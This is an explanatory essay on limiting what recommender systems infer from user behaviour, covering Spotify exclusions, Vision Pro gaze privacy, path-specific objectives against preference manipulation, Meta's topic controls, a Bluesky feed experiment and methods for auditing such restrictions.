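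### Leaving out sleep music

**Exclusions** let users correct the system's assumption that everything they do reflects their taste. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) reports that this assumption fails for music. People play music to fall asleep or exercise, put on songs for their children, and share accounts. More than 30 percent of the listening by the engineer who started the project was sleep music, which filled their recommendations with quiet piano pieces when they wanted funk and dance music. Millions of others used music this way, and they used recommendations less than other listeners did.

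In February 2023 Spotify added a button that tells its systems to treat plays from a chosen playlist as if they had never happened. The team had to settle several questions that any exclusion raises:

- **Past behavior.** The exclusion covers earlier plays as well as later ones. Otherwise, someone who had played white noise every night for a year might have waited months to notice a difference.
- **The same track elsewhere.** If the listener plays an excluded track from outside the playlist, it still counts.
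- **Similar music.** Spotify does not guess what else the person might want to leave out, because one click is not enough evidence.
- **Other uses of the data.** Lists such as Recently Played still include the excluded plays because they report what the person listened to and make no claim about taste.

These choices make the rule easy to understand, but plays started outside an excluded playlist still count. Suppose that 30 of someone's 100 plays in a week are sleep music, 25 from an excluded playlist and 5 from a search. The system counts 75 plays, of which 5 are sleep music, so the share falls from 30 percent to about 7 percent. If the person usually starts sleep music by searching, the exclusion has little effect. Since October 2025, listeners have also been able to exclude single tracks, according to VICE's *Spotify Now Lets You Exclude Songs From Taste Profile*.

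Spotify describes the effect of exclusion slightly inconsistently. In *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*, it says that excluded listens will have "less impact" on recommendations, then gives an example in which they "won't affect" playlists such as Discover Weekly. A user who wants to exclude those listens completely would need to know which description is correct.

### Keeping gaze private

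Apple's Vision Pro headset doesn't show apps where the wearer is looking. The wearer selects a button by looking at it and tapping two fingers together, so the headset has to track the eyes constantly. The operating system does this tracking and passes only the selection to the app. Apple explained in a statement quoted by AppleInsider that what people look at, and for how long, "may reveal our thought process." According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy*, Apple doesn't receive the eye data either.

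If someone using a news app looks at a headline about a cancer treatment for ten seconds and then selects the football scores, the app learns only about the selection. This restriction is stronger than Spotify's because it doesn't depend on the app developer's good behavior or require the user to find a setting. But apps can still record how long a page stays open and where the person stops scrolling, which may reveal much of the same interest.

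The rule also prevents helpful uses, such as helping to predict from people's gaze which chatbot answers they prefer. *Where You Look Is Personal*, which Tech Policy Press published after Apple announced the headset, observed that Apple's rule was not the industry standard and that other companies were interested in using eye tracking for attention monitoring and advertising.

**Processing data on the user's device** limits who sees the evidence, but the system on the device can still draw the inference. A feed that ran entirely on a phone could keep showing the phone's owner videos about an illness without anyone else knowing why. Anything the device sends out can also reveal what the system has learned, as with Coco's written summaries. Apple's protection is effective because it combines local processing with a rule about what leaves the operating system.

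### Removing the reward for changing people

A system can read every signal correctly and still have an incentive to change what its users want. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a training method that removes this incentive. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

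Their method scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part of the world had developed as it would have under some default action. Suppose a feed can show either a frightening health video, with a 30 percent chance of a click, or a chess video, with a 50 percent chance. Either way, it will show ten more health videos later. The frightening video would make the viewer anxious and raise the chance of a click on each of the later videos from 20 to 60 percent.

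| First video | Clicks, counting the change in the viewer | Clicks, with preferences held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening health video | 0.3 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.3 | 0.3 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.3 |
| Chess video | 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.5 |

Under an ordinary long-term objective, the feed scores higher by frightening the viewer than by showing chess. The path-specific objective reverses this because it doesn't count the clicks that come from making the viewer anxious.

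The feed can still respond if the viewer changes for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the shortest path, and the agent could push them into the river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person, while one trained with a path-specific objective takes a longer route. If the person falls in by accident, the second agent takes the shortest path.

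They also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They tried three ways to set the default, including freezing users' initial preferences and assuming random recommendations. All three reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, lost little accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time.

Preferences still drifted, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics more often. The method removes a system's incentive to change preferences deliberately, but it does not protect people whose preferences are easily changed by accident. It also depends on an estimate of how preferences would otherwise have developed. Designers generally need further assumptions to measure this by experiment for effects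 more than one step ahead.

### Removing a topic from "Your Algorithm"

Many users can now edit a list of the interests a recommender has inferred about them. Meta's "Your Algorithm," for example, shows people topics it has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove some. The list shows users what the system has concluded about them, which a general description of a recommender can't do.

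Facebook began accepting written requests in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that these requests take effect immediately in the main feed and Reels. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested," Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked. This question is an improvement because "not interested" could refer to the topic, the person who posted it or the tone.

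Because Meta combines these requests with its existing signals, Trattner asks what happens when a request conflicts with the person's later behavior. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. On Threads, requests to the similar "Dear Algo" feature last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta's example uses include seeing more posts during a basketball game and avoiding posts about a show one hasn't watched yet.

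A temporary boost makes sense for a basketball game, but a temporary effect would be wrong for a removal, which people may reasonably expect to last. Suppose a feed estimates a 90 percent probability that someone wants videos about an illness, and a removal divides the odds by 20. The probability falls to 31 percent. If each illness video the person later finishes multiplies the odds by 1.2, five of them raise the probability to 53 percent, and the topic may return. But the person may have watched those five because relatives sent them.

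The numbers are invented, and Meta may give removals much more weight than this. But if a system treats a request only as a signal, enough later behavior can outweigh it, and the user has no way to know how much is enough. Since December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI to personalize feeds. Someone who removed the illness from the list might then ask Meta AI about a friend's test results without intending to bring the topic back.

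Trattner wants each request to have a clear scope and duration. Showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and reading one related article should not end a pause early. He would let a softer "show less" request adapt to later behavior if its meaning is clear. A person should also be able to cut disaster videos while keeping a local newspaper, and still find the newspaper's disaster coverage by searching. A general reset like Instagram's does not offer this kind of selective control, because personalization starts again from later behavior. TikTok says that its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

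In Meta's *User Control*, the "Not interested" control informs the recommendation system, and the X on a post trains it to deliver fewer posts like that one. Users can also snooze suggested posts for 30 days. A list of hidden words works more like a rule. For example, a vegetarian can hide suggested posts whose captions include "steak."

Trattner's demand seems right when someone explicitly removes an interest, because that person has considered the system's inference and rejected it. To meet that demand, a platform has to filter unrequested posts about the topic out of the feed, whatever their score, and also stop inferring the interest again from later behavior. With only the filter, the profile would still label the person as interested in the illness, and the feed might show hospital dramas and vitamin advertisements instead.

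Lasting removals have drawbacks too. Topics overlap, so a filter that hides posts about an illness could also hide a friend's fundraising appeal. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect and wants the interface to show how it interpreted a request so that the user can correct it. People also forget what they have removed. If someone who excluded a topic starts searching for it every day, the platform can ask whether to restore it, as long as the exclusion stays in place if the person doesn't answer.

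These controls also help only the people who use them. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has argued that the conversation with the system "became one-sided" as recommendations replaced following. But Social Media Today predicts that people won't use Your Algorithm, even if they ask for control, because they want convenience. It gives no usage figures, but its prediction fits how rarely people use other controls.

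### What restrictions cost

Platforms often defend their use of behavioral signals by arguing that feeds would be worse without them. A chronological feed gives some idea of how much worse, because it uses only the accounts a person follows and the time of each post. In the studies of Twitter and X described earlier, the algorithmic feed increased engagement compared with the chronological one, but people rated the posts it chose only slightly higher.

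A more recent experiment compared three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build ranking algorithms. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* reports that William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They randomly assigned each user to one feed for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and surveyed the users weekly. They published the results in *Nature* in May 2026.

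One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity," ranked posts lower if they came from people who post constantly. It also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed increased outrage and political content compared with the chronological feed, by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. If 10 in every 100 posts in the chronological feed expressed outrage, about 14 would in the engagement feed before the election and 18 after it. People with the engagement feed also came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts.

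Avoiding this had little downside by the study's measures. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

This is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about channel restrictions, because the diversified feed changed how posts were ranked without closing off any source of evidence about the reader. Bluesky's users lean left, and two months may be too short to see whether people gradually leave. The researchers' engagement algorithm may also have been less effective than those of large companies, which have far more data and practice. If so, the experiment would understate what a large platform would lose by abandoning its own algorithm.

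Spotify's figures suggest that a well-chosen exclusion can even increase use. By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used the button. On average, they were playing about 4 percent more recommended music than before and nearly 10 percent more music overall. But these people chose to use the button, and may have been starting to listen more anyway. Spotify also tested showing a message about the button to visitors to about 100 playlists, such as Deep Sleep, and reported gains among those who used the button. Comparing everyone who saw the message with similar people who did not would give a fairer estimate.

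To measure how much worse a recommender performs without one type of behavioral data, a platform should retrain it without that data and randomly assign users to the old or new version. It should compare the two groups' survey answers as well as their time spent. Retraining matters because a model built to use watch time will work badly if engineers switch that input off without retraining it, which makes the restriction look more harmful than it is. The platform should also report results for new users, who have little other history for the system to use.

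If time spent falls by 5 percent and people are just as satisfied, the company has lost advertising revenue but users may have lost nothing. Noticeably worse recommendations for newcomers would harm users, and the platform could respond by asking newcomers a few questions when they join.

### How to audit a restriction

An auditor should begin by tracing where the blocked data go. Engineers may have removed watch time from the ranking model's inputs but left it in the labels, in a stored profile or in an older model whose predictions the new one uses. Old inferences can also remain in place for months if a restriction applies only to new data, unlike Spotify's, which covers past plays.

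Even removing a signal completely may achieve little, because a model can reconstruct it from other signals. Suppose an app stops recording watch time but still logs when each video starts. If one video starts at 9:00:00 and the next at 9:01:30, the first was on the screen for about 90 seconds. A model can learn to use these gaps between start times, without an engineer calculating them, if they help it predict what people will do.

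The auditor can measure the problem by training a separate model to predict the blocked signal, or the inference the block was meant to prevent, from everything the system may still use. Suppose a platform could use watch time to identify 80 percent of people who were anxious about their health, while wrongly flagging 20 percent of everyone else. If the remaining signals identify 75 percent and wrongly flag 22 percent, blocking watch time has protected almost nobody. The auditor needs volunteers who agree to reveal their anxiety for this test, because secretly labeling users would break the rule that the test is meant to check.

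This test shows what the system could infer, but not whether it does. To check that, an auditor can set up pairs of test accounts that follow the same people and click the same things. One account in each pair lingers on illness videos while the other scrolls past, and the auditor compares their recommendations. Because feeds also vary by chance, the auditor needs some pairs that behave identically. If the lingering accounts get illness videos 9 percent of the time and their partners 4 percent, while identical accounts typically differ by half a percentage point, then lingering still affects the feed.

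How much reconstruction matters depends on the reason for the restriction. If the designer blocked watch time because the system was misreading it, a rebuilt version will probably bring back the same mistakes. If the aim was to let people linger without consequences, comparing the paired accounts is the most relevant test. If people have a claim that the platform should not infer their health, the rule should prohibit the inference regardless of which signals the platform uses, and an auditor should check whether recommendations vary with people's health status.

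Diagrams can help auditors decide where to look. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws arrows between a system's decisions, its goal and the parts of the world that connect them. The arrows alone show which facts the system could have an incentive to observe and which it could have an incentive to control. One example is a classifier for job applications that should not use a candidate's ethnicity. For a feed, a path from its recommendations through the user's preferences to its reward would reveal an incentive to change those preferences. The method can miss a problem if the designer leaves out an arrow, so it complements tests on the working system.

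Tests of a lasting correction need to run for as long as the correction does. Trattner proposes checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline, because news topics fade on their own. If illness videos fall from 10 percent of a feed to 4 percent after a request, but also fall to 5 percent for similar people who made no request, "show less" accounts for only one point of the drop. An auditor should also have some test accounts open a few articles about the topic after removing it, since that is when a weak removal is most likely to fail.

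One audit is not enough because the system will change. Meta explains in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* that its models and their input signals change frequently. A new input could unintentionally reconstruct a blocked signal, so a platform should repeat the tests whenever it adds an input or retrains a model, and delay the release if the blocked behavior affects recommendations again.
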